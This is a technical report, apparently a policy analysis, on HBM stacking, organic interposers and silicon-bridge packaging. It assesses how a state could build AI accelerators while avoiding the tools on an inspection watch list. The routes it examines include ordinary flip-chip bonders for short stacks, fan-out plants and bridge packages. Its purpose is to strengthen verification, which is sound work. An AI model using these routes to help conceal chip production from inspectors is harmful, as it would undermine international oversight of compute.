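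The market estimate of 152 sales in 2024 may also understate the number of machines to find. TrendForce reports that Samsung's subsidiary SEMES alone delivered nearly 100 in the year to June 2024. Wang reports that Micron bought dozens from Hanmi in 2024 and ordered about 50 more in 2025.

Suppliers' service records could also help inspectors find bonders that are missing from the register, if the machines need frequent maintenance. During a price dispute in 2025, Hanmi withdrew its engineers from SK hynix's HBM line and began charging for maintenance it had previously done for free. Hanwha opened a technology centre beside the same site so that its staff could check the company's machines often, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Semitek Opens Technology Center Next to SK Hynix*.

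### Could an ordinary flip-chip bonder replace them?

In ordinary flip-chip assembly, a machine places a die face down on a substrate, with solder bumps between them, and an oven then melts the solder. Lee and colleagues describe a very similar process. The main differences are that HBM dies are much thinner and that the machine has to keep placing them accurately as the stack grows. Eitan reports that TC bonders usually place dies to within 2 micrometres. An MR-MUF line might tolerate a less accurate machine, because molten solder tends to pull a slightly misplaced die into line.

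Height makes everything harder. A stack has to sit level with the processor so that one cold plate can cool both, and the processor's silicon is 775 micrometres thick. Each extra layer must therefore come out of the thickness of the dies and the gaps. Tom's Hardware reports that SK hynix mass-produces 12-layer HBM4 but still has the 16-layer version in qualification with customers. The gaps in the taller stack are half as high. For the dies, TrendForce gives a thickness of 30 micrometres. (Tom's Hardware gives about 50, but sixteen dies of that thickness would exceed the height limit by themselves.)

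Nobody appears to have published a test of ordinary flip-chip bonders at these heights. The judgements below are inferences from SK hynix's experience.

| Layers | Capacity with 24-gigabit dies | Relevant evidence | Could an ordinary flip-chip bonder do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 GB | The height limit leaves room for thicker, stiffer dies | Probably |
| 8 | 24 GB | SK hynix joined eight dies in one reflow without bonding pressure | Possibly, with good control of warpage |
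| 12 | 36 GB | SK hynix had to add a burst of heat for each die | Doubtful |
| 16 | 48 GB | The dies are thinner still and the gaps half as high | Very unlikely |

Experience would matter as much as the machine. 大原 (2026), in *なぜ巨大チップは歪んで壊れるのか？*, a Japanese column on processors, discusses SK hynix's recent paper on packaging HBM4. The company found no voids in its 12-layer stacks, and the electrical resistance of the joints barely changed in reliability tests. But it explains these results only by saying that it thoroughly optimised the process and materials. The columnist suspects that the missing details are the key to the process. A newcomer would have to work them out for itself.

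The two kinds of machine could also overlap. A flip-chip bonder that can heat each die enough to melt solder could do the tacking, whatever its maker calls it. Inspectors would therefore need to define the tracked tool by what it can do, such as place thinned dies accurately and heat them one at a time.

A state limited to shorter stacks would mainly lose memory capacity. The HBM4 standard, as Eitan describes it, allows 4 to 16 layers and has a 2,048-bit interface, so a four-layer stack need not have less bandwidth than a taller one. Eight four-layer stacks with 24-gigabit dies would hold 96 gigabytes, compared with 80 gigabytes for an H100. With the 16-gigabit dies that SK hynix used in HBM3, they would hold 64 gigabytes. A program that needed more memory could spread its data over more accelerators, but they would have to communicate more with each other.

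### Fluxless bonding

Flux leaves residue that becomes harder to clean out as the gaps shrink. Fluxless bonding removes oxide from the solder by other means, such as formic acid vapour or plasma. Eitan warns that formic acid can leave salt crystals, which cause voids when the molding compound flows in. He prefers his company's plasma process, whose only by-product is water vapour, and reports a successful 16-layer sample made with a major HBM supplier.

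SK hynix began a full evaluation of fluxless bonding in late 2025, aiming to use it for all its 16-layer HBM4. According to TrendForce, the results fell short of expectations, and the company decided to keep Advanced MR-MUF for 16-layer HBM4 and HBM4E. It still expects to need a new method above 20 layers and regards fluxless bonding as a step towards hybrid bonding.

Fluxless bonding would not help a state avoid tracked tools. ASMPT removes the oxide inside the TC bonder. Chiang and Wang report in *Hanwha Semitech advances fluxless bonding to address HBM packaging strains* that Hanwha is also developing fluxless bonding machines to get past the limits of TC bonding in taller stacks. A maker that adopted either company's method would depend even more on specialised bonders.

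### The return to shorter stacks

By late 2026, a limit of eight layers was less clearly a serious handicap than it had been when every new product was taller than the last. Herald Economy's *HBM 수율·수명 충족해야 하이브리드 본딩 도입* (2026) reports that a senior director at SK hynix warned in September of heat, yield and packaging bottlenecks in stacks of more than 12 layers. It also cites a TrendForce report that Nvidia, which had planned to use 12-layer HBM4E in its Rubin Ultra accelerator, was considering 8-layer HBM4E or older HBM4 with 8 or 12 layers.

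On 28 October, SK hynix gave investors a different reason for the change. It said that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and that some were choosing shorter stacks to get more of them. With 240 memory dies, a maker can build twenty 12-layer stacks or thirty 8-layer ones. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) quotes the same explanation but also mentions heat and yield problems with 12-layer stacks. The shortage and these technical problems may both have contributed to the change.

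Denser dies make up for much of the capacity lost by stacking fewer layers. *SK하이닉스 "HBM 적층 단수 하향, 주문이 공급 2배 상회 영향* (이, 2026) reports that SK hynix made this point about 8-layer HBM4E. The company's 12-layer HBM4E holds 48 gigabytes (SK hynix, 2026), so an 8-layer version would hold 32, only 4 gigabytes less than 12-layer HBM4 with 24-gigabit dies. A violator with older DRAM could not match these capacities, but it could build stacks as tall as some that Nvidia was considering for a flagship product.

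### The verdict on MR-MUF

SK hynix's version of MR-MUF does not escape the packaging watch list. It removes the film and the need to finish each joint under pressure, but the line still has TC bonders that inspectors could track. That seems unlikely to change soon, since Hanmi sells a bonder for HBM4 and plans to launch another model in 2027 (Chiang, 2026, *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch, expands 2.5D AI chip packaging*). MR-MUF also does not replace the silicon interposer.

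The oven and molding press are too common to be worth registering, but the molding compound is more distinctive. SK hynix has had an exclusive agreement with the materials company Namics, although TrendForce reports that the agreement is close to expiring. Inspectors could ask suppliers to report sales of compounds made to fill the narrow gaps between stacked chips, which might reveal an undeclared packaging line.

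MR-MUF does not obviously lower yield for an experienced maker. Tom's Hardware puts SK hynix's HBM3E yield at about 70 percent. If all the losses came from stacking 12 layers, the success rate would be about 97 percent per layer. A newcomer would probably start with a lower rate, but shorter stacks would help. The worked example assumes 95 percent per layer for a newcomer. At that rate, about 81 percent of four-layer stacks would work, compared with 54 percent of twelve-layer stacks.

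The main gap in the watch list is a simpler version of MR-MUF, in which ordinary flip-chip bonders build stacks of four or perhaps eight layers. With this method, the state would not need TC bonders to make the memory. Each stack would hold two-thirds less than a 12-layer stack if it had four layers, or one-third less if it had eight, and nobody outside the industry knows what yield to expect. The state would still have to connect the memory to a processor, and a silicon interposer line would require equipment on the watch list.

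## Organic and redistribution-layer interposers

A redistribution layer (RDL) consists of copper wires in a polymer insulator. A stack of these layers can carry signals between a processor and its HBM without a silicon interposer. Companies call this stack an RDL interposer or an organic interposer.

TSMC's version of the method, CoWoS-R, has been in volume production since 2023, according to the company's product page, *CoWoS*. Amazon uses it in its own AI accelerators. The method replaces only the silicon interposer line, one of the two entries on the packaging watch list.

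### Building the wiring

The manufacturer starts with a rigid carrier, either a round wafer or a rectangular panel. It coats the carrier with polymer and opens small holes in the polymer for the vertical connections. It then deposits a very thin metal seed layer and covers it with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography machine exposes the wiring pattern, a developer washes out channels in the resist, and copper plating fills them. Finally, the manufacturer strips the resist and etches away the seed metal between the wires, which would otherwise short them together. Engineers call this a semi-additive process, and each repetition adds a layer of wiring.

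CoWoS-R is a chip-last process, in which the manufacturer finishes the wiring before mounting the processor and memory on microbumps. Patel (2022), in *Advanced Packaging Part 2*, contrasts this with InFO, an older TSMC process that places the dies first and builds the wiring around them. Chip-first packages don't need microbumps between the dies and the wiring, but faulty wiring wastes good dies. The dies can also shift before the wiring goes on, so some wires miss their contacts.

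The package substrate beneath an RDL interposer is also made of copper and polymer, and some suppliers offer substrates with unusually fine lines. But a substrate maker laminates dry films onto both sides of a permanent core and patterns them with lasers, whereas TSMC builds its redistribution layers with lithography and other tools closer to those of a chip factory. Even a fine-line substrate is still the board at the bottom of the package, and the RDL interposer is a separate thin part that sits on top of it.

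Several OSATs, the contract companies that assemble and test chips, offer something similar. They call it "fan-out" because the wiring spreads beyond the edges of the die. ASE, the largest, calls its version FOCoS, and a variant with small silicon bridges joins processors to HBM in AMD's MI200. Amkor calls its version High-Density Fan-Out. Amkor's *Heterogeneous Integration Using Organic Interposer Technology* (2020) presents it as a replacement for silicon interposers with TSVs. A state would therefore find relevant experience at several companies besides TSMC.

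### How many wires fit

Wires on an RDL interposer are wider than those on silicon, so fewer fit side by side. The number of lines per millimetre in one layer is

1000 / (width + space),

with both measured in micrometres. Engineers write the two numbers together, so "2/2" means wires 2 micrometres wide with gaps of 2 micrometres. TSMC gives this as the minimum for CoWoS-R. Hu and colleagues made 0.8/0.8 wiring for the silicon pieces in CoWoS-L. At the coarse end, Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026), in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*, report that ASE used 5/8 wiring on a large test panel.

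| Width/space (μm) | Lines per mm in one layer | Width needed for HBM3's 1,024 data lines | Width needed for HBM4's 2,048 data lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/8 | 77 | 13.3 mm | 26.6 mm |
| 2/2 | 250 | 4.1 mm | 8.2 mm |
| 1/1 | 500 | 2.0 mm | 4.1 mm |
| 0.8/0.8 | 625 | 1.6 mm | 3.3 mm |

The memory dies in SK hynix's eight-layer experiment measured 10.5 by 9.5 millimetres, so a single layer of 2/2 wiring could fit all the data lines of HBM3 along one edge of a stack, and barely fit those of HBM4. That excludes command signals, power and the grounded wires that shield signals from one another. Putting a ground wire between neighbouring signals doubles the width, so HBM4 at 2/2 would need 16.4 millimetres and at least two layers.

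The contacts under the memory also limit the space for wiring. Kudo, Tanaka and colleagues work through this problem for HBM3 in *Signal Integrity of 2-μm-Pitch RDL Interposer for High-Performance Signal Processing*. With two signal layers, 12 signals have to pass between neighbouring contacts in each layer. The contacts are 10 micrometres across and 73 micrometres apart from centre to centre, which leaves a gap of 63 micrometres.

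Twelve unshielded 2/2 lines need about 50 micrometres, counting the spaces at each end, so they fit. With a ground wire on both sides of every signal, they need 102 micrometres and don't fit. The designer can either halve the dimensions to 1/1, which reduces the width to 51 micrometres, or spread the signals over four layers.

Newer memory makes this harder. Ahmad and colleagues cite Samsung's estimate that HBM4E could need twice as many interposer layers as HBM3E. They describe an eight-layer version of CoWoS-R, which they believe is close to CoWoS-R's current limit, and a nine-layer organic design by the chip company Marvell. Extra layers also lower the yield, as they do in a memory stack. If 98 percent of layers were made correctly, for example, about 89 percent of six-layer interposers would work, compared with 83 percent of nine-layer ones.

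### Speed and energy

A signal on one wire disturbs its neighbours, and this crosstalk gets worse as the data rate rises. Kudo and colleagues simulated HBM3 links 7.1 millimetres long at 6.4 gigabits a second per line. The unshielded 2/2 lines went outside the permitted voltage range, while the shielded 1/1 lines stayed well within the specification. Their company, Dai Nippon Printing, had made a panel with the finer wiring, but the signal results are all simulated.

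Shielding also works at TSMC's coarser dimensions, but it takes more layers. Yang and colleagues placed ground wires between the signals on CoWoS-R and measured HBM3 links with two test chips. They report the "eye width", the share of each bit's time slot in which the receiver can read it reliably. At 8.6 gigabits a second, a slot lasts 116 picoseconds, and the receiver could read the bit reliably for about 56 of them.

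| HBM link on an organic interposer | Data rate per line | Bandwidth per stack (calculated) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3, 7-nanometre test chip | 7.2 Gb/s | 0.9 TB/s | Measured, eye width above 0.56 |
| HBM3, 3-nanometre test chip | 8.6 Gb/s | 1.1 TB/s | Measured, eye width 0.48 |
| HBM3, same wiring design | 9.2 Gb/s | 1.2 TB/s | Simulated, eye width 0.595 |
| HBM3E in Amazon's Trainium3 | 9.6 Gb/s | 1.2 TB/s | Reported product specification |
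| HBM4, 3-nanometre test chip | 12 Gb/s | 3.1 TB/s | Design target |

The HBM4 row comes from GUC (2025). GUC, a Taiwanese chip-design company, had just sent the design for manufacture. In April 2026 it demonstrated HBM4 at 12 gigabits a second on CoWoS, though possibly on a different version of CoWoS (GUC, 2026). Ahmad and colleagues also report that GUC measured a link on CoWoS-R at 32 gigabits a second per line, but that link connects processor dies to each other.

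SemiAnalysis reported that HBM3 at 6.4 gigabits a second did not work on the original CoWoS-R but did work on an improved version, CoWoS-R+. *Organic Interposer CoWoS-R+ (plus) Technology* (Lin, Liu and Jeng, 2022) describes the improved version, which added high-density capacitors. On an RDL interposer these capacitors are separate parts, so a state copying this route would also have to make or buy them. GUC says it has validated its HBM3E interface in working chips on both CoWoS-S, with embedded capacitors, and CoWoS-R, with separate ones.

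Once the signals are shielded, the coarser wires have an advantage. Hu and colleagues' 2-micrometre wires were also slightly thicker than their 0.8-micrometre ones, so they had nearly three times the cross-section and about a third of the resistance. As a result, they transmitted a larger share of the signal at high frequency.

Amkor's 2020 paper goes further and puts the limit for a silicon interposer at about 4 gigahertz, which now looks too low. Samsung has since designed a silicon interposer for HBM4E at 12 gigabits a second, and a line alternating between 0 and 1 at that rate has a frequency of 6 gigahertz.

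The energy per bit depends largely on the wire's capacitance, *C*, the charge it holds per volt. If the voltage swing equals the supply voltage, *V*, charging the wire draws *CV*² from the supply. In random data, a quarter of bits require a change from 0 to 1, so the average is about *CV*²/4 per bit, excluding the circuits at each end.

Polymer insulation generally gives wires a lower capacitance than silicon dioxide does, but nearby ground wires raise it. TSMC claims lower resistance and capacitance for its RDL wiring, and Marvell (2025) claims lower power for its design, but neither company reports energy per bit. There is no obvious reason to expect a large energy penalty.

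Shorter wires would save more energy. Marvell's custom HBM4E design moves part of the memory interface into the base die and cuts the wiring from 6.5 to 1.5 millimetres. At the same voltage and capacitance per millimetre, the shorter wires would use 77 percent less energy. The design would also deliver 4.1 terabytes a second from one stack with only 1,024 channels, but it needs a new base die made in an advanced logic process. A state that could not get such a die would have to use the longer standard connection.

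### Amazon's accelerators

Amazon's Trainium line is the best evidence that this route works at scale. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025) report in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* that Trainium2 and Trainium3 both use CoWoS-R, with six copper layers. Another SemiAnalysis article lists Trainium2's packaging as "CoWoS-S / R", so some Trainium2 chips may have used silicon interposers.

Neither chip has one large interposer. Each package contains two assemblies, each with a processor die and two HBM stacks, and the halves communicate through the package substrate. This slightly slows a processor die when it needs data from the other half's memory. In return, the interposers can be much smaller. At the defect density assumed for the newcomer in the worked example, 61 percent of 2,500-square-millimetre interposers would be good, compared with 78 percent at half that size. (The defect density of an organic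 interposer could be quite different.)

An accelerator with an organic interposer can still have fast memory. Trainium2 ran its memory at only 5.7 gigabits a second per line, but Patel and colleagues attribute this to Samsung's HBM3E rather than the interposer. With memory from SK hynix and Micron, Trainium3 reaches 9.6 gigabits a second, the highest speed they had seen for HBM3E. Its four stacks supply about 4.9 terabytes a second, about one and a half times the bandwidth in the earlier H100 example.

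Marvell announced in May 2025 that an RDL package for a large cloud company was entering volume production. The package has four HBM stacks, 1,390 square millimetres of silicon and six wiring layers, and each processor die has its own interposer. This may well be Trainium2, which Marvell designed, so an analyst shouldn't count the two as separate products without further evidence.

The project also shows how hard the design work can be. According to Patel and colleagues, Marvell struggled to design the Trainium2 interposer and needed help from another design company, Alchip, to produce a workable one. Marvell had years of experience and access to TSMC. A newcomer without either would probably need several attempts, even with all the right machines.

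### Yield, warpage and larger panels

Companies say little about yield. Lin and colleagues describe CoWoS-R's yield as "excellent" in their summary, but this is the manufacturer's own description and is little use in a calculation. Cost is slightly better evidence. According to TrendForce's *Blackwell Enters the Scene* (2024), CoWoS-S is the most expensive member of the CoWoS family. However, CoWoS-R's lower cost could reflect cheaper materials and processing as much as better yield.

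Silicon dies expand less than the package substrate when heated, which warps the package and strains the solder between them. An RDL interposer is flexible enough to absorb some of that strain, and TSMC says this greatly reduces the stress around the solder bumps. Ahmad and colleagues report that TSMC chose CoWoS-R for a recent cooling experiment partly because it tolerates warpage better. The test package had four large dies, eight HBM stacks and an interposer of about 2,700 square millimetres, the maximum TSMC now gives for CoWoS-S.

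Kudo and colleagues warn that additional wiring layers increase warpage and make the connections less reliable. This is one reason they prefer two layers of fine wiring to four layers of coarse wiring.

Manufacturers increasingly want to build the wiring on rectangular panels, since large rectangular packages waste much of a round wafer. Engineers at Onto Innovation, an equipment maker, give estimates in Chip Scale Review (2026) for packages of what works out at about 6,500 square millimetres:

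| Carrier | Packages | Area used | Carriers for 1,000 packages (calculated, no losses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mm wafer | 6 | 55% | 167 |
| 310 × 310 mm panel | 12 | 81% | 84 |
| 510 × 515 mm panel | 30 | 74% | 34 |

Using large panels instead of wafers is a large saving for a commercial manufacturer. A state making only a thousand accelerators would gain little, because it would need only 167 wafers, which is already a small amount of work. Panels would matter more for a hundred thousand accelerators, which would need about 3,300 large panels or 16,700 wafers.

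Larger panels are harder to align because they distort unevenly during processing, so a correction that works at one corner can be wrong at another. Onto's engineers found yields of 40 to 90 percent when the lithography machine corrected a panel zone by zone. Correcting each die individually is more accurate but slow. On one panel in a production trial, 98.8 percent of the checked positions lined up well enough. Onto was promoting its own yield-prediction software. These figures cover only alignment, so broken wires or bad solder joints would lower the final yield.

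The panel demonstrations that Ahmad and colleagues describe are still some way from a finished accelerator. ASE made three wiring layers on a 600-millimetre panel, then cut it into quarters so that existing machines could do the assembly. The materials company Resonac made 2/2 wiring on a 320-millimetre panel, but demonstrated the steps separately. At ASE's 5/8 dimensions, HBM3's data lines alone, without shielding, would take up 13.3 millimetres of one layer, which is more than the longer side of SK hynix's die. CoWoS-R still uses round wafers.

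### What happens to the equipment list

Switching to an RDL interposer removes most of the steps that make a silicon interposer line distinctive.

| Step | Silicon interposer | RDL interposer at 2/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A silicon wafer that stays in the package | A temporary carrier |
| Vertical connections | Deep TSV etching, copper filling and wafer thinning | Shallow holes through each polymer layer |
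| Wiring | Copper set into silicon dioxide and polished flat | Copper plated into patterned resist |
| Lithography | Fine patterns, with several masks stitched together for large interposers | Coarser patterns on a wafer or panel |
| Capacitors | Etched into the interposer | Separate parts added to the package |
| Die attachment | Microbumps | Microbumps, or none if the dies go in first |

This part of the process needs no TSV etchers or wafer-fab wiring. It still needs lithography, copper plating and die attachment, but fan-out plants already use all three for ordinary products. A list of only silicon interposer lines would miss a fan-out plant even if it openly made accelerators.

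Finer wiring would again require some of the specialised equipment. Ahmad and colleagues report that the industry has gone from 10/10 wiring in about 2015 to 2/2 today, with 1/1 as the next target. Below 2 micrometres, manufacturers are moving towards setting copper into trenches and polishing it flat, as they do on silicon. Kudo and colleagues avoided this at 1/1 by etching away the seed metal with plasma, but that also requires a machine that the basic process does not. A state content with HBM3 could stay at 2/2 and add more layers.

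Existing fan-out plants would be the easiest to convert. Patel notes that most smartphones contain fan-out packages, so plenty of these plants exist. But in 2022 he judged that most OSATs could not match TSMC's wiring density.

Coarser wiring would not necessarily rule a plant out. By the same arithmetic, a plant limited to 5/5 could fit five unshielded lines between neighbouring contacts in Kudo and colleagues' HBM3 layout. It would need at least five signal layers instead of two, and probably more because its contacts would be larger. The memory might also have to run more slowly to limit crosstalk. At 3.2 gigabits a second per line, each HBM3 stack would still supply about 0.4 terabytes a second, so eight stacks would roughly match the H100 example.

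A substrate plant would need more new equipment. It already plates copper on large panels, but its laser patterning is too coarse for this work, so it would need finer lithography, better coating machines and cleaner rooms. Display plants routinely coat and expose large sheets of glass, but would have to learn to plate thick copper wires and attach dies. Dai Nippon Printing's 300-by-400-millimetre panel suggests that a company outside the usual group of chip packagers can master fine wiring. Neither conversion looks impossible for a determined government, though either would probably take longer than adapting a fan-out plant.

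### Attaching the dies without a TC bonder

A TC bonder can mount the processor and HBM on the interposer, but the joints do not seem to require one. In Chip Scale Review, Lee, who leads 3D packaging development at ASE, writes that microbump processing uses plating, resist patterning and standard reflow equipment that OSATs already have. He gives a typical microbump spacing of 40 to 100 micrometres. The HBM3 contacts in Kudo and colleagues' design fall within that range, at 73 micrometres.

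The dies are easier to handle than those inside an HBM stack. A processor die can stay at its full thickness, which makes it much stiffer than a thinned memory die, and there is only one layer of dies to attach. In the ASE process that Patel describes, the wiring is also still on its rigid glass carrier when the dies go on, which should help keep everything flat in the oven. Large dies can still warp, and manufacturers may prefer TC bonders for the tightest spacings or the best yield. A state willing to accept some losses could probably do without TC bonders.

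The choice would also have little effect on the number of bonders needed. The accelerator in the worked example needs ten placements on the interposer, compared with 96 for the memory dies in its HBM stacks. Even if a plant used TC bonders for the interposer step, it would need far fewer than the memory maker.

An RDL interposer therefore avoids the second entry on the watch list, with at most a modest loss of performance for HBM3 and HBM3E. A state with a hidden store of HBM could use this route without any tracked tools. A state that had to make its own HBM could try to avoid both entries by combining RDL interposers with short HBM stacks built on ordinary flip-chip bonders. Amazon's products show that the interposers work, but there has been no public test of making the memory this way.

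## Embedded silicon bridges

A silicon interposer has fine wiring over its whole area, but the processor and memory need it only where their edges face each other. A silicon bridge is a small silicon die that carries fine wiring across the gap between two facing edges. Coarser copper wiring handles the other connections, which mostly supply power and carry signals out of the package.

Manufacturers embed bridges in two ways. TSMC molds them into an interposer and calls the package CoWoS-L. Intel sets them in cavities in the package substrate and calls the result EMIB, for embedded multi-die interconnect bridge. EMIB-T is a newer version whose bridges contain TSVs. Both methods use much less silicon than the reference route, and none of the pieces is large.

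### Bridges molded into an interposer

The 2023 paper by Hu and colleagues describes how TSMC builds CoWoS-L. The bridges come from ordinary 300-millimetre silicon wafers with TSVs, and TSMC tests them before use. One kind has copper set into silicon dioxide, with 0.8/0.8 wiring. The other has copper plated into a polymer, as in an RDL, with 2/2 wiring. The rest of the process goes as follows:

1. TSMC builds tall copper pillars on a carrier wafer. They will carry power and signals vertically.
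2. A machine places tested bridges on the carrier among the pillars.
3. Molding compound fills the gaps, and a polisher flattens the surface.
4. One redistribution layer on the front links the pillars and bridges to the microbumps.
5. TSMC attaches the processor dies and HBM stacks and encases them in more molding compound.
6. A second redistribution layer goes on the back, followed by larger solder bumps. TSMC then cuts the wafer up and mounts each piece on a package substrate.

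The paper calls this a chip-last process, but the back layer goes on after the expensive dies. A fault in that layer would waste the dies, though its wiring only has to reach the larger bumps.

The test package had three processor dies, eight HBM stacks and more than ten bridges. Its interposer measured 43 by 58 millimetres, or about 2,500 square millimetres, which matched the largest CoWoS-S interposers of the time. TSMC did not need to stitch masks together to make it. The package could also hold more of the capacitors that steady the power supply, because defects limit these to about 300 square millimetres per piece of silicon and each bridge can have its own.

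To test reliability, the team linked contacts into long chains and measured their resistance before and after stress. The packages went through 1,500 cycles between −40°C and 125°C, 264 hours of damp heat at 110°C, and 1,500 hours at 150°C. The resistance did not change significantly. The paper gives no yield. It says only that TSMC "bonded" the dies to the interposer, so TSMC could have used an oven or a TC bonder.

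In a companion paper, *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, Hou, Lee and colleagues enlarged the design to about 4,000 square millimetres, with 18 bridges, six processor dies and twelve HBM stacks. Their mechanical samples showed that the structure held together, but not that it could compute. The authors warn that mounting the interposer on its substrate becomes a bottleneck once the longer side reaches 75 to 85 millimetres. Die-attach equipment can handle 65 millimetres. A state copying the smaller design would stay below that limit.

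### Blackwell and the wording of the watch list

Nvidia already uses CoWoS-L in its main products. TechInsights took apart a B200, an accelerator from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and reported that it contains two processor dies of nearly the maximum printable size and eight HBM3E stacks, all on CoWoS-L (*NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis*, 2025). Earlier Nvidia accelerators used a single silicon interposer.

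According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB-T packaging technology set for fab rollout this year*, every Blackwell processor needs CoWoS-L, as does its successor, Rubin. Nvidia secured more than 60 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2025 and 2026, so CoWoS-L probably accounts for most of what TSMC now packages. AMD uses it too. TrendForce expects CoWoS-L to remain the main package for AI chips through 2028, according to the Taiwanese news report *英特爾 EMIB-T 量產推進 業界看有利台積電先進製程放量* from 聯合新聞網.

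The packaging watch list therefore has a gap even if nobody tries to evade it. Its second entry covers lines that can make silicon wafers with TSVs and dense wiring over a large enough area. A fab that makes CoWoS-L bridges meets the TSV and wiring conditions but not the area condition. Read literally, the entry would miss the accelerators Nvidia now sells, although it would cover those Nvidia has stopped promoting.

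This matters more at an undeclared line than at TSMC's own sites, which inspectors would presumably visit under any agreement. Inspectors could drop the area condition, but they would then have to register every fab that can put TSVs and moderately fine wiring on a small die.

### Bridges set in the substrate

Intel has made EMIB packages in volume since 2017. Each bridge sits in a cavity in the organic substrate, and the dies mount directly on the substrate above it. The package has no interposer for the manufacturer to build or attach.

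The original EMIB bridges have no TSVs, which keeps them simple and cheap. Power has to travel around each bridge through the substrate, and the voltage drops along the way. Tom's Hardware says this was acceptable for products such as Ponte Vecchio, an Intel data-centre processor that used an older generation of HBM, but not for accelerators with HBM4.

EMIB-T sends power straight up through the bridge. Ahmad and colleagues report Intel's claim that this cuts the voltage drop by 68 to 80 percent. The bridge also has added capacitors and a copper mesh for power, and the version Intel showed has ten metal layers, four of them for signals. It is much harder to make than the original bridge, but the original is more of a problem for inspectors because a fab can make it without a TSV etcher.

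Tom's Hardware's *Intel details new advanced packaging breakthroughs*, a report from a 2025 conference, gives the main specifications of EMIB-T. The contacts over the bridge are 45 micrometres apart, with 35 planned and 25 in development. Links between processor dies run at 32 gigabits a second per line or faster. The largest packages would measure 120 by 180 millimetres and contain more than 38 bridges and 12 full-size dies.

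Tom's Hardware later put the energy use at about 0.25 picojoules per bit, although according to the conference report, Intel had not released a figure. If 0.25 is right, moving the H100 example's 3.3 terabytes a second would take less than 7 watts, a tiny share of an accelerator's power.

### Who was adopting EMIB in 2026

The largest reported customer is Google, which designs its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs). In June 2026 The Information reported that Google had ordered more than three million TPUs from Intel for 2028. Reuters said it could not verify the report in a story carried by The Standard, *Alphabet taps Intel to make three million in house chips*.

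In that version, Intel would "manufacture" the chips, but *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) describes the order as packaging. Packaging is more plausible because Taiwanese industry sources expect TSMC to keep making the processor dies of customers who move their packaging to Intel. SemiAnalysis has also said that Google's next TPU, code-named Humufish, will use EMIB-T, according to *SemiAnalysis：谷歌下一代TPU将采用英特尔EMIB-T封装* (龙). If Intel is late, Google's fallback is CoWoS.

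In November, Microsoft became the first company to publicly confirm that it would use EMIB for its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*. The announcement did not include a product, volume or date.

On 4 December Intel announced that it had started first production of a very large EMIB-T package for a customer. According to 聯合新聞網's *英特爾9倍光罩封裝啟動首批生產 三家記憶體廠HBM通過驗證*, the package is about 120 millimetres square and has more than 20 bridges, and customers can choose HBM from any of three suppliers. Intel expects volume to rise in 2027. Unimicron, which makes the substrates, gives the same year for mass production, according to Wang (2026) in *Unimicron says Intel's EMIB-T will not reach mass production until 2027*. EMIB-T is therefore in production but still scarce, while plain EMIB has been in production for nearly a decade.

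Experience with bridges is also spreading. Intel has outsourced some EMIB assembly to Amkor's plant in Songdo, South Korea. Wang (2026) reports in *AMD opens EFB front beyond CoWoS, putting Taiwan substrate trio in play* that AMD is turning to a bridge package called EFB. Ahmad and colleagues describe another from SPIL, a Taiwanese OSAT. Inspectors who watched only TSMC and Intel would miss several companies that know how to package chips with bridges.

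### Yield and cost estimates

In 2026, a 90 percent yield figure for EMIB circulated widely. Wccftech's *Intel's EMIB Hits 90% Yield as Analyst Signals Foundry Breakthrough* (2026) attributed it to the analyst Jeff Pu. Another analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo, treats it as the yield EMIB-T reached while Intel was validating the technology, which differs from the yield of a product in volume production. According to TrendForce's *Intel's EMIB Reportedly Gains Traction at Google, Meta* (2026), Kuo thinks going from 90 to 98 percent is much harder than reaching 90, and he puts TSMC's starting target for its larger CoWoS packages at about 98 percent.

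By Feng and Ma's formula, a maker with a 90 percent packaging yield wastes dies worth 11 percent of those it ships, compared with 2 percent at a 98 percent yield. With HBM in short supply, that is a serious handicap for Intel. It would have little effect on a state that wanted 1,000 accelerators, since the state would have to start 1,111 packages instead of 1,021.

The substrates are harder to make. Wang reports that three suppliers of EMIB-T substrates were aiming for an initial yield of just 50 percent. Pu's figure is consistent with this if he counted only packages assembled on good substrates. If the maker tests substrates before attaching chips, a bad one wastes only the board and its bridges. In December Intel said substrate yield was ahead of its year-end target but didn't give a number.

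Analysts at Bernstein estimate that EMIB costs a few hundred dollars or less per chip, while CoWoS for a Rubin-class accelerator costs $900 to $1,000. Tom's Hardware reported these figures, citing Investing.com. Even if the gap is real, it is small compared with the price of an accelerator.

### Bandwidth, warpage and placement

TrendForce's *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025) says that EMIB's bridges have limited area and wiring density, which restricts bandwidth, and that signals travel farther and arrive slightly later than with CoWoS. TrendForce thinks these drawbacks are why EMIB appeals more to companies designing custom chips than to makers of general-purpose AI processors, such as Nvidia.

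These drawbacks probably aren't inherent in bridges, since Nvidia relies on them in Blackwell. Bridges also have plenty of room for the wires. One of Intel's test packages has a bridge 3 millimetres wide and 18 millimetres long. In a single layer of 2/2 wiring, HBM4's 2,048 data lines would take up 8.2 millimetres of that length, or 16.4 millimetres with a ground wire beside each signal. An EMIB-T bridge has four signal layers.

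Ahmad and colleagues report that Intel has also simulated EMIB-T with HBM4E. At 12 gigabits a second per line, the receiver could read each bit reliably for about 67 percent of its time slot, and at 16 gigabits for more than 60 percent. Those speeds correspond to 3.1 and 4.1 terabytes a second per stack. Simulations by the seller are weak evidence for a new product, but a state would accept much lower speeds. Its engineers would more likely struggle with the power supply, where Intel trails TSMC. Intel reports 500 nanofarads of capacitance per square millimetre of bridge, compared with TSMC's 1,100.

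Warpage should be easier to control with embedded bridges than with a silicon interposer, because only a small part of the substrate contains silicon. But the substrates are getting very large. Ahmad and colleagues saw that a test package Intel displayed, which was 240 millimetres square, was severely warped. Hou and colleagues' packages, which were 91 millimetres square and had a stiffening ring, warped by no more than 200 micrometres at room temperature and 120 micrometres at 240°C.

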